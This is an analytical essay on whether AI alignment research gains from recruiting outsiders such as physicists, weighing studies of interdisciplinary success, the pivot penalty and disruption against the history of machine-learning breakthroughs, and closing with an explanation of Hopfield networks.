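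Another commenter reported that recruiting for raw ability hadn't worked. They had organised a symposium on corrigibility (roughly, getting an AI to accept correction) and sought out high scorers from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The people who succeeded in the field over the long term were instead those who were highly motivated, had already read a lot about AI risk, reasoned carefully and were willing to share their work online.

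This is one recruiter's experience, and it is less at odds with Wentworth's view than it seems. Almost everyone at such a symposium is extremely able, so differences in ability within the group may predict little about who succeeds, even if ability matters a great deal in general. The recruits were also students, whereas Wentworth wants people with years of technical study. Success here may also mean producing visible work and staying in the field, a measure that Wentworth thinks rewards the wrong people.

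The same commenter gives an example that is more awkward for Wentworth: Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent time at OpenAI. In the commenter's judgement, Aaronson worked on what his familiar techniques could reach and did little for AI safety. Wentworth wants physicists because they bring familiar techniques. Those techniques can help them make progress on hard problems, but can also draw them to a new set of easier ones.

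### A mostly separate community

If physicists do come, Wentworth thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the existing field, with its own venues, because otherwise they will learn to value whatever the field already praises. He points to ILIAD, a conference for alignment theorists, where he met many people who seemed to be making progress on the core problems and wanted to talk to each other.

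Suppose the invented field of 100 people fills its empty posts every year. If half the recruits always choose the hard problem, the field settles at 20 people on the hard problem and 80 on the easy one. If recruits instead copy the people who are still there, the number on the hard problem shrinks towards zero. A separate community could stop the copying, and going from nearly nobody to 20 people would be a big improvement. But its members would still need funders, so the selection against people who work on the hard problem would remain.

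Alignment has had a community of this sort before. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI once supported, thought the essay was good but pointed out that it omits MIRI's history. She credits MIRI with solid contributions to the mathematical study of agents, but thinks it became something of an echo chamber, engaged too little with earlier research out of hubris, and was poorly organised. When MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. Some newcomers may therefore have avoided the hard problems because the best-known theorists had told them that working on them was hopeless.

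Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but did not want the conference drawn into a culture war. He considers mathematical work on alignment neglected and possibly crucial, but thinks that dismissing the mainstream makes such work harder to advocate. If theory does pay off, he expects it to do so by engaging with "pretty mundane, prosaic things". The scientists whom the commenters held up as models of long, independent thought were not very isolated. One commenter found that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though nobody in the thread knew how many were about science.

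## Studies that find an advantage for outsiders

Premise 4 is that outsiders are more likely than people trained in machine learning to produce the missing concepts. This could be false even if people trained in machine learning avoid the hard problems. Kuhn's remark about young inventors and newcomers supports the premise. He reasoned that such people have spent little time working by the old rules, so they more easily notice that the rules have stopped working. But in a footnote he called the point about youth a cliché that badly needed systematic investigation.

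Alignment researchers have mostly traded examples when arguing about whether outsiders have an advantage. Wei Dai, a former cryptographer and longtime participant in AI safety debates, once asked why founding AI safety had been left to students and other very young people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wasn't surprised. He thought young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, since older people are more shaped by existing paradigms and have more to lose. Dai replied that every field he could think of had much more established founders: cryptography, game theory, decision theory, the theory of computation and algorithmic information theory. He conceded that these fields were all fairly narrow and mathematical at the start.

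Some of Dai's examples could support either side. Alan Turing was in his early twenties when he worked out the theory of computation. John von Neumann was already a famous mathematician when he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote the founding book of game theory, so he was an established researcher but an outsider to economics. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* has a longer list, including a draper who was the first to observe bacteria and a musician who discovered Uranus. It counts people from other disciplines, people outside institutions and people early in their careers as outsiders. These lists leave out the outsiders who tried to make discoveries and failed. Studies that count large numbers of people or papers can provide better evidence, although they define outsiders differently.

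### Specialists from other disciplines

Companies offer prizes on the website InnoCentive for solutions to research problems, usually ones their own laboratories have failed to solve. Anyone can enter, and the company judges entries without knowing who wrote them. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, posted by 26 companies to as many as 80,000 registered users. At least one full problem statement was opened by 14,659 users, and 993 submitted a solution. The companies declared 49 problems solved and gave prizes to 59 people.

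Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the people who had submitted solutions, and 320 gave complete answers. They asked how far the problem lay from each person's own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each extra step raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This was significant at the 10% level, meaning that a result this strong would occur less than one time in ten if distance made no difference.

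That effect is small and fragile. The simple correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out the 36 people who had worked in teams, the result narrowly missed statistical significance even at the 10% level. The average answer was 2.9, so the typical entrant worked somewhat inside the boundary of their own field. Works in Progress presents the finding as a general rule that greater distance made success more likely, without saying how small the increase was.

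The entrants weren't amateurs either, since 65% had doctorates and another 19% had some other advanced degree. Once Jeppesen and Lakhani accounted for distance and other factors, people who listed fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win, again at the 10% level. So the study doesn't support recruiting generalists, and if anything it favours specialists from other fields. In one case, a company and its consultants couldn't work out whether a particular pathology mattered toxicologically, and a protein crystallographer settled the question with methods common in her field. Nearly three quarters of the winners said they had based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Wentworth expects physicists to help in much the same way.

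Jeppesen and Lakhani also treated women as outsiders of a different sort, since earlier research had found that women often work at the margins of scientific institutions. Seven of the 32 women in the survey had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men. This difference is much larger than the one for distance, but it is based on only seven women who won. Women were less likely to enter after opening a problem, so those who did may have been surer of their solutions.

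Outsiders had advantages in the contests that they might not have under research funding. The companies' own specialists had usually tried the problems first, sometimes for years, so few of those left could be solved easily with an insider's methods. Entrants also chose their own problems. A crystallographer who saw no use for crystallography in a problem could skip it without wasting anyone's time or money. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against concluding that experts from remote fields make the best solvers, and suspect that being too far from a problem's field would be a disadvantage.

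They also think a company can use such a contest only if it can state the problem clearly and say what would count as a solution. InnoCentive's staff helped write up each problem in two or three pages, with criteria for success. An alignment problem specified this clearly might well attract a useful solution from someone in an unexpected field. But researchers can't specify a problem this way if they still disagree about what it means for a network to have a goal. The ELK contest also had no laboratory test that could confirm a winning entry.

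Outsiders also turn up uninvited. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, looked for them in about 10 million biomedical papers, 149,000 physics papers and 2.4 million patents, all published by 2000. They first needed a measure of how unexpected a combination is. Their model looks at which journals papers have cited together in the past, and gives each journal i a set of probabilities θ_id, one for each underlying field d that the journal might belong to. The surprise of a combination h of journals is then

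surprise(h) = −log ∑_d ∏_(i∈h) θ_id.

For each field, the formula multiplies the probabilities that each journal belongs to it, then adds up the products. The sum is the probability that all the journals belong to the same field, and the surprise is minus its logarithm. Suppose there are only two fields, physics and biology. Two physics journals, each with a probability of 0.9 for physics and 0.1 for biology, belong to the same field with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so their surprise is about 0.2. If one is replaced with a biology journal, whose probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the sum falls to 0.18 and the surprise rises to about 1.7. Shi and Evans applied the same formula to the keywords that describe what a paper is about.

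They then considered three possible sources of surprising papers: authors with varied careers, teams that combine people from different fields, and what they call expeditions, in which researchers from one field publish in a distant one. To measure an expedition, they average 1 − θ_i·θ_v over every journal i in which the paper's authors have published. Here v is the journal that published the paper, and the dot means multiplying the two journals' probabilities field by field and adding up the results. A team that had published only in the physics journal would score 0.18 for another paper there and 0.82 for a paper in the biology journal.

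Shi and Evans count a paper as a hit if it is among the most cited 10% of its year. In biomedicine, the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, so roughly 35% of them were. The hit rate also rose with more varied careers and more mixed teams, but more slowly. The pattern in physics was similar, with an even larger advantage for expeditions. In patents, expeditions had no significant association with hits.

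The lack of an advantage in patents suggests that outsiders' papers may do better because reviewers hold them to a higher standard. Shi and Evans could study only papers that had passed peer review, and they themselves suspect that the high impact of surprising work depends on the scepticism it meets there. Suppose biologists and visiting physicists each send 1,000 papers to biology journals, 50 from each group would become hits, and the editors accept all of those. If the editors accept 500 of the biologists' papers, 10% of the published ones are hits. If they distrust physicists and accept only 143 of theirs, 35% are hits. The physicists look 3.5 times as successful, although the two groups are equally good. Patent examiners don't defend the borders of a discipline in this way, so we would expect the advantage to disappear in patents, as it does. Shi and Evans offer a different explanation,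 that expeditions are so common among inventors that they no longer signal anything special.

A funder who hires physicists pays for all 1,000 papers, including the ones that nobody publishes, so the 35% is little guide to how often a recruit would succeed. Other researchers have found a "pivot penalty", a drop in a paper's impact as its author moves further from earlier work. Shi and Evans gave their 2019 preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, a bolder title than the final version, in which they claim only that surprise and impact are related and call for experiments to find out whether expeditions cause advances.

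A highly cited paper also need not introduce a new concept. One of the 15 most cited papers ever describes a computer program for searching databases of proteins and DNA. It drew on a very surprising mix of journals, but its subject matter was only in the 15th percentile for surprise. Papers that won Nobel prizes, by contrast, combined unusual subject matter but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans attribute this to prize committees, which belong to disciplines and may undervalue work that crosses between them. It could also mean that many of the deepest discoveries come from people pursuing unusual ideas within their own field.

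### Researchers from neighbouring subfields

Established researchers may also keep good outsiders out of a field, in which case counting only those who get in would understate what outsiders could do. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A program that matches papers by wording and keywords identified the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. Azoulay and colleagues compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

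After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decrease. Most of the extra papers were good, if citations are a fair guide.

| How often scientists cited the paper, compared with others of the same year | Change in the number of papers by non-collaborators |
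|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the lower three quarters are too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence than the hit rates for expeditions, because a death opens a subfield to newcomers more or less by accident, and the count includes mediocre papers as well as excellent ones. If the newcomers had been no better than the people already there, the number of mediocre papers should have increased too. Editors may still have been stricter with newcomers, though it is hard to see why they would become stricter after a death.

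The newcomers' backgrounds matter more for premise 4. Azoulay and colleagues calculated what share of each author's previous papers belonged to the subfield. They found that most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in it, and much less came from rivals already working there. But the typical subfield contained fewer than 80 papers at the time of the death, so a biologist could count as an outsider by taking up a problem from a nearby laboratory. The authors whose backgrounds the study could trace all held posts at American medical schools or grants from the National Institutes of Health. By this standard, a machine-learning researcher who moves from image recognition to interpretability is also an outsider.

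The outsiders' papers addressed the subfield's mainstream questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and seldom built on the dead scientist's work. But they rarely made earlier approaches obsolete, as a scientific revolution would. Azoulay and colleagues chose the life sciences partly because biology had a settled framework throughout the period, so they were studying what Kuhn called normal science. They also point out that studies have found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a new paradigm. Accepting a paradigm is easier than inventing one, though, so Kuhn could still be right about inventors.

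Hardly any of the 452 eminent scientists could have blocked outsiders directly, since only three had recently sat on panels that award grants and another three had edited journals. More likely, outsiders had stayed away because they doubted they could compete with a famous incumbent. Non-collaborators' output rose by 13% after the death of a scientist with an above-average citation record, but by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one, and the smaller rise could be chance. Fewer outsiders also seemed to arrive where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group or where the dead scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels.

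Similarly, MIRI's pessimism may have discouraged newcomers to alignment from taking up the problems it had worked on. If so, the field might gain from making newcomers feel more welcome to work on them, whether or not it recruits from other disciplines. But Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions. The newcomers in their study published no more in total than before, so the extra papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A dominant figure may also be useful when a field is young, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on each other's results. Alignment researchers who want a first paradigm presumably want someone to become that dominant.

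### People who have never published

Kuhn's very young inventors are another group, since most of them trained in the field they later changed. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, looked for them in 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020. They measured the share of each paper's authors who were beginners, meaning those who had published nothing before the year the paper came out.

Their main measure of success is a disruption score, which is meant to show whether a paper replaced the work it built on. Let N_i be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. The score is

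D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

The disruption index, D, runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the new paper and its references, to 1, when every later paper cites only the new paper. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 30 cite only its references, D is (60 − 10)/100, or 0.5.

Papers with a larger share of beginners tended to be more disruptive. The correlation was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how papers ranked. The correlation was positive in every decade and in all 19 disciplines, including computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Teams with more senior authors tended to be less disruptive. Among teams with the same share of beginners, those whose other members had a record of disruptive work produced more disruptive papers, which suggests that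 beginners benefit from working with experienced people who have done disruptive work.

However, the score depends heavily on what a paper cites. If the paper in the example had cited famous sources instead of obscure ones, so that 930 later papers cited only its references, D would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 even though the paper's ideas and readers were the same. Kamal and Baten found that beginners cite less popular work, which they take as a sign of wide reading. Citing less popular work could also raise beginners' scores without their ideas being any better. Kamal and Baten checked the result with another measure and found that beginners' papers cite more unusual combinations of journals, but that measure also depends on the choice of references.

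On average, teams with more beginners received fewer citations, the measure that the studies of expeditions and dead scientists used. The exception was among the most disruptive 10% of papers, where greater disruption went with more citations only for teams made up almost entirely of beginners. Kamal and Baten stress that their results are correlations. For example, supervisors might give unusual projects to students and safer ones to colleagues who need to renew grants.

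Most beginners are also not outsiders in the sense that matters for alignment, because they may be new to publishing but not to the discipline. A machine learning doctoral student who has just written a first paper counts as a beginner, but Wentworth's physics postdoc, who has probably published several, does not.

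## Studies that find a cost to changing fields

Wentworth's physics postdoc has a record in one field and would have to start again in another. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how such moves usually turn out, and their results count against premise 4.

They took authors with at least five papers and compared the journals that each new paper cites with the journals the same author had cited over the previous three years. Let r be a list of how often the new paper cites each journal, and p the same list for the author's earlier papers. The size of the pivot is then

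pivot = 1 − (r · p) / (|r| |p|).

The fraction is 1 when the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before and 0 when no journals overlap, so pivots run from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two journals, one for physics and one for biology, and a physicist who has cited only the physics journal writes a biology paper. If the paper cites the physics journal eight times and the biology journal six times, the fraction is 8/10 and the pivot is 0.2. If it cites only the biology journal, the pivot is 1.

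Three authors who published on COVID-19 in 2020 are examples of small, medium and large pivots. One had been studying a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot of 0.18. Another had studied immunity to HIV and influenza and had a pivot of 0.51. The third had modelled urban crime before forecasting the epidemic and had a pivot of 0.95.

Hill and colleagues found that among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Large pivots are even rarer among the very best papers. From the top 10% of papers by citations to the top 0.1%, papers in the lowest tenth of pivot sizes are three to seven times as common as papers in the highest tenth. This counts against the argument that changing fields is a gamble and alignment only needs a few gambles to pay off, because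 large pivots should then be common among the very best papers.

These figures leave out papers that no journal accepted. Hill and colleagues therefore followed 1.07 million preprints, which researchers post online before publication. Within five years, journals had published nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots, but only two thirds of those with the largest. If 2.2% of the published large-pivot preprints become hits, then about 1.5% of all large-pivot preprints become published hits.

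### Whether the move causes the drop

Weaker researchers may change direction more often, and this seems to explain part of the gap. In a sample of authors with several papers in the same journal, the chance of a hit was 7.5 percentage points lower at a pivot of 1 than at a pivot of 0. When Hill and colleagues compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers, the difference was 4.1 points, so nearly half of the gap came from differences between people.

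Reputation could explain some of the rest, since readers may overlook a paper by an author they don't know. But even among papers by the same author in the same journal, whose readers presumably know the name, the chance fell by 3.1 points. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (2025) finds that work that crosses disciplines gets slightly better or slightly worse evaluations depending on the type of crossing and the journal, so reviewers don't seem to be uniformly hostile to it.

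Hill and colleagues also studied researchers who had changed direction for reasons outside their control. When a journal retracts a paper, researchers building on it often have to work on something else. Hill's team compared 18,505 authors who had cited a retracted paper at least twice, but had not written it, with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected authors' pivots grew by 0.037 on average and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

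That would imply a fall of 19 points for a full pivot, far more than the 4.1 points found by comparing authors with themselves. The retractions probably hurt these authors in other ways, such as by invalidating results they had planned to use. A physicist who chooses to work on alignment has suffered no such loss, so the experiment is better evidence that a penalty exists than of how large hers would be.

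COVID-19 may be a closer parallel to alignment, because it drew people from many disciplines into a suddenly urgent problem. The papers were too recent to judge by citations, so Hill and colleagues used the past hit rate of the journal that published each one. They again found a penalty, in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors or grants, but it was much less consistent across fields. Larger pivots went with weaker journals in 89.5% of fields for other papers from 2020, but in only 59.5% of fields for COVID papers, when chance alone would give about 50%. The COVID figure is noisy because some fields had only a few dozen COVID papers. Still, the penalty for changing fields may be smaller when the problem is new and nobody has worked on it for long.

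The fall doesn't seem to be smaller for researchers early in their careers. Among authors with the same recent output, the fall within each author's own work was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career and 3.1 points after ten years. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied people who switched even earlier, using 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large public research university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject. After accounting for grades and other differences, the average switcher was 5.3% less likely to be admitted, and at any given time enrolled switchers were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than other students.

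However, the switchers published about as much as other students and received about as many citations. They were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort by citations, and there was no consistent sign that they were more likely to be in the top fifth by publications. So students who switch this early seem to lose time, but their research seems no worse and no more likely to be exceptional. But reaching the top fifth of a doctoral cohort is much easier than creating a new paradigm. Xiang and colleagues also found that having a referee who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, although by their main measure this result could be due to chance.

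### Unusual ideas on familiar foundations

Papers with large pivots tend to be novel for science as a whole as well as for their authors. Hill and colleagues suggest that what they lack is a grounding in conventional work. The idea comes from Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, who studied 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals, they compared how often papers cite the two together with how often that would happen by chance:

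z = (observed − expected) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the number expected by chance. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a familiar pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper novel if at least a tenth of its pairs scored below zero. They called it conventional if its median score was in the upper half of all papers' medians. A hit was a paper in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

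| Hit rate | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers combined a large majority of very familiar pairs with a few unusual ones, but only about 7% of papers did this. Uzzi and colleagues point to Newton, who presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry rather than the calculus that had helped him find them.

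The loss of conventional grounding can't fully explain the pivot penalty. In the table, novel papers without that grounding were hits 5.33% of the time, compared with 9.11% for novel papers that had it. That is still above average, whereas the papers with the largest pivots were hits only 2.2% of the time. Hill and colleagues also found that the penalty was just as steep among papers that were almost equally conventional. A newcomer could cite the right classic papers and still not know which results specialists privately distrust, or which approaches several groups have already tried. Much of the missing knowledge is probably of this kind, which a reference list wouldn't reveal.

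Working with people who have that knowledge may help. In Uzzi and colleagues' data, 49.7% of papers with three or more authors were novel, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers, and the teams' papers were no less conventional. Duede and Evans (2021) argue in *The Social Abduction of Science* that insiders can recognise an anomaly, while outsiders are more likely to know a pattern that would explain it, so discoveries often come from conversations between them. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, anyone in the room could have seen his screen glow, but only someone who knew that magnets deflect cathode rays could tell that something else was causing the glow.

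Duede and Evans's argument is philosophical and the team figures are only correlations, but both count against Wentworth's proposal that physicists should form a mostly separate community. Duede and Evans add that insider and outsider are relative roles. A machine-learning researcher who has seen a model behave strangely is an insider to that anomaly, and may be a useful outsider to a philosopher studying what goals are.

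### Replacing an idea

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, doubt that breakthroughs come mainly from unusual combinations. They calculated Uzzi and colleagues' measure of novelty and the disruption score for 41 million papers. The disruption score is high when later papers cite a paper but not its references. More novel papers tended to be less disruptive. They argue that this is because a new idea can replace an old one only if it does the same job better. A microwave oven with a built-in television would be new, but people would still buy ordinary ovens and televisions.

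Li and colleagues' main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Turing cited seven works, all standard mathematics and logic, so the paper scores as highly conventional. But it replaced Kurt Gödel's treatment of formal systems with one based on machines, and its disruption score is 0.71. In a larger set of highly cited disruptive papers, they found that the most disruptive were also closest in topic to the best-known work each one cited.

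Some of the negative correlation may come from how the scores are calculated. Li and colleagues compared two versions of each of 2,461 works, to rule out differences between authors, and found that disruption fell as novelty rose. But one of these works had 11 references in its first version and 47 in its second. A longer list gives later papers more references they might also cite, which lowers the disruption score even if the ideas haven't changed. It can also raise the novelty score by including more unusual pairs of references. The ten breakthroughs they examined most closely came from a survey that asked scientists to name disruptive papers, so we would expect those papers to have high disruption scores.

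A breakthrough within one topic can also come from someone trained outside it. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA has the highest score on their list, 0.96, and its model replaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's triple helix within a year. Crick had trained as a physicist. The finding is therefore better evidence about what outsiders should work on than about whether to recruit them. It suggests that outsiders do better to learn one of alignment's existing problems and try to beat the current answer than to apply a favourite framework to alignment in general.

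In a comparison relevant to recruiting theorists, Li and colleagues had a language model sort papers with more than 500 citations into theories, methods and findings. The methods had an average disruption score of 0.032, compared with 0.013 for the theories. After accounting for field, decade and team size, the gap was about five percentile points. The theories lasted longer. By 2024, the overlap between the 5,000 most cited theories of one decade and those of the next was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for methods, where 1 would mean no change.

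This is weak evidence against hiring theorists. The gap in disruption is small, and Li and colleagues treat Turing's paper as a theory. Theorists also invent methods. Public-key cryptography, for example, depends on number theory. Disruption is the right measure only if alignment already has a dominant idea that needs replacing. If the field is still looking for a first paradigm, it may need a theory that lasts for decades.

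### Why the studies disagree

The studies that favour outsiders mostly measure something different from the studies that find a cost. For example, Shi and Evans identify expeditions by where authors publish, whereas Hill and colleagues measure pivots by what authors cite.

These two measures can differ for the same paper. If a biology journal published either of the physicist's two possible papers, Shi and Evans would count both as equally long expeditions. Hill and colleagues would give the first a pivot of only 0.2, because she is still drawing mostly on physics, and the second a pivot of 1. Expeditions could therefore do well and pivots badly if outsiders succeed when they use methods from their own field and struggle when they don't. The crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem with methods common in her field fits this pattern. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but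 it is consistent with Wentworth's view of how physicists would help.

Distance varies too. Azoulay and colleagues' outsiders were mostly other life scientists, and many may have made quite small pivots.

Several of these studies rely on citations, which may undervalue outsiders. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper, argues that the benefits of pivoting were underexplored and that the rewards might come later. Delay doesn't seem to explain the penalty, which is similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years. But citations also go to the person who wrote the paper, so if an outsider's clumsy paper leads three specialists to better ideas, the field gains a lot and the outsider's record may not show it.

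The age of a field probably matters as well. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies of disruption, most of which report a decline, and notes that the exceptions are often in young or fast-moving fields. One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, though another found that AI patents became less so. A study of 647,000 physics papers found newcomers' work more disruptive, much as Kamal and Baten found for beginners. A newcomer to a young field has fewer results to learn and fewer strong answers to beat than a newcomer to a mature one. The inconsistent penalty among COVID papers also suggests that a field's age matters.

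### An outsider's share and an outsider's chance

Even a complete list of famous outsiders can show only what share of breakthroughs outsiders made. A funder needs to know how likely a given outsider is to make one. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as in these invented fields.

| | People who try | Chance for each | Expected breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A, insiders | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
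| Field A, outsiders | 10,000 | 0.4% | 40 |
| Field B, insiders | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Field B, outsiders | 20 | 5% | 1 |

In field A, outsiders make two thirds of the breakthroughs, so historians can find many examples of their success. But a funder with one post to fill should hire an insider, who is five times as likely to succeed. In field B, outsiders make only one breakthrough in 21, yet the funder should hire an outsider, because there an outsider is more likely to succeed than an insider.

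Dividing outsiders' share of the breakthroughs by their share of the people who tried shows how an outsider's chance of a breakthrough compares with the average. The ratio is 67% / 91%, or about 0.7, in field A, and 4.8% / 2.0%, or about 2.4, in field B. A ratio above 1 means that an outsider does better than the average person who tries. Counting the people who tried is hard. In Jeppesen and Lakhani's contests, 6% of the people who submitted a solution won a prize, but only 0.4% of those who opened a problem did. In alignment it is even less clear whether to count a mathematician who read about ELK, thought about it for a weekend and gave up.

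### What carries over to alignment

Outsiders who move into alignment will probably need time before they do their best work, and a funder who judges them by their first papers may drop them too early. Hill and colleagues' measure looks back only three years, so a physicist who stays in alignment for four years and keeps citing the same journals will no longer register as having made a large pivot. The penalty therefore applies mostly to people who have recently changed fields. We can't tell from it whether she would later do better or worse than someone who started in machine learning.

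The size of the penalty is unlikely to be the same in AI alignment. Citations measure what other researchers found useful, but if Wentworth is right that most of the field works on the wrong problems, a paper on the right ones might get few citations. The measure of how far researchers pivot also works less well in computer science, because databases often treat each year's conference as a new journal, so an author who goes to the same conference every year can appear to be changing direction. Three small computing subfields are among the few fields where larger pivots were associated with more hits, although the larger computing subfields show the usual penalty.

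The penalty also doesn't automatically favour machine-learning researchers, who change direction too if they stop training models and start studying what it means for a network to have a goal. Premise 4 depends on who has more to learn, which varies with the problem. A machine-learning engineer has much less to learn than a physicist before building better probes. But Wentworth's latent variables and De Blanc's maps between ontologies consist mostly of probability theory, and a statistician or a mathematical physicist may have less to learn before working on them than an engineer who has spent five years making models train faster.

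## Who made machine learning's own breakthroughs

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create modern machine learning, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hopfield is a physicist, which makes him a strong example for people who want alignment to recruit physicists. But Hinton is not a physicist, and one prize is a small sample.

A larger sample needs a rule for who counts as an outsider. A person's degree and recent publications can lead to opposite answers, as with the imaginary physicist who had spent five years at an AI company, so the table applies both tests to ten turning points. People count as insiders by degree if theirs is in computer science, artificial intelligence or statistics, and by publications if they had spent five years publishing on machines or models that learn. "Mixed" means that the main authors differed or had only recently changed subject.

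| Turning point | Main authors' training | Their previous five years | By degree | By practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | Rosenblatt: psychology | Statistical analysis of psychological surveys | Outside | Outside |
| Hopfield network, 1982 | Hopfield: physics | Physics of biological molecules | Outside | Outside |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Rumelhart: psychology; Hinton: artificial intelligence; Williams: mathematics | Neural networks and models of perception | Mixed | Inside |
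| Temporal-difference learning, 1988 | Sutton, Barto: computer science | Reinforcement learning | Inside | Inside |
| Support vector machines, 1992 | Vapnik: statistics; Boser: electrical engineering; Guyon: physical sciences | Learning theory, neural networks | Mixed | Inside |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever: computer science; Hinton | Neural networks | Inside | Inside |
| Diffusion models, 2015 | Sohl-Dickstein: biophysics; Ganguli: physics | Training of probabilistic models, theoretical neuroscience | Outside | Inside |
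| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | Christiano, Leike: computer science; Amodei: biophysics | Theory of algorithms, reinforcement learning, speech recognition | Mixed | Mixed |
| Transformer, 2017 | Mostly computer science | Machine translation, neural networks | Inside | Inside |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Kaplan, McCandlish: physics | Theoretical physics, then neural networks from 2018 | Outside | Mixed |

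People with degrees from outside the field contributed to seven of the ten turning points. Only Rosenblatt and Hopfield were new to learning machines, and their work is more than forty years old. The diffusion team and some of the people behind backpropagation and support vector machines had outside degrees but had already worked on learning machines. The other three turning points came from people who had both trained and worked in the field.

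### A memory built like a magnet

Hopfield's network stores patterns and can recover one from a damaged copy. It has N nodes, each with a value s of +1 or −1 (Hopfield's first version used 1 and 0), and a connection of strength w_ij between each pair of nodes i and j. To update node i, the network adds up the other nodes' values, weighted by their connections:

h_i = ∑_(j≠i) w_ij s_j.

The node becomes +1 if h_i is positive and −1 if it is negative. Hopfield assumed that every connection is equally strong in both directions, which allowed him to give each state of the network an energy,

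E = −∑_(i<j) w_ij s_i s_j.

Node i contributes −s_i h_i to this sum, and the update gives s_i the same sign as h_i, so an update can never raise the energy. The energy therefore falls until no single change would lower it further.

To store a pattern, Hopfield set each connection to the product of the pattern's values at the two nodes it joins. Take four nodes and the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The connections within the first pair and within the second pair are +1, and the other four are −1. The stored pattern has an energy of −6. Flipping the last node, which gives (+1, +1, −1, +1), raises the energy to 0. At that node h is −3, so it flips back and the network recovers the pattern. To store several patterns, Hopfield added up their products for each connection. He estimated that a network of N nodes can store about 0.15N patterns this way, or four or five with 30 nodes.

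The energy formula came from the physics of magnets, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet that influences the others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) notes that the update rule also has a counterpart there. Physicists normally know the forces between atoms and look for the low-energy states, but Hopfield chose the low-energy states and looked for connections that would produce them, as the physicist Haim Sompolinsky explains in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024).

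Connections between real neurons are not symmetric, so a biologist might have been reluctant to assume that they were. Hopfield, however, was used to physical systems whose large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on such details. This is perhaps the best example in the table of how an outsider can drop an assumption that insiders would keep.

Other physicists had tried before Hopfield. Sompolinsky (1988) credits William Little with pointing out the analogy with magnets in 1974. At a symposium in 1973, Leon Cooper, who had already won a Nobel Prize for work on superconductivity, discussed how connections could store memories.

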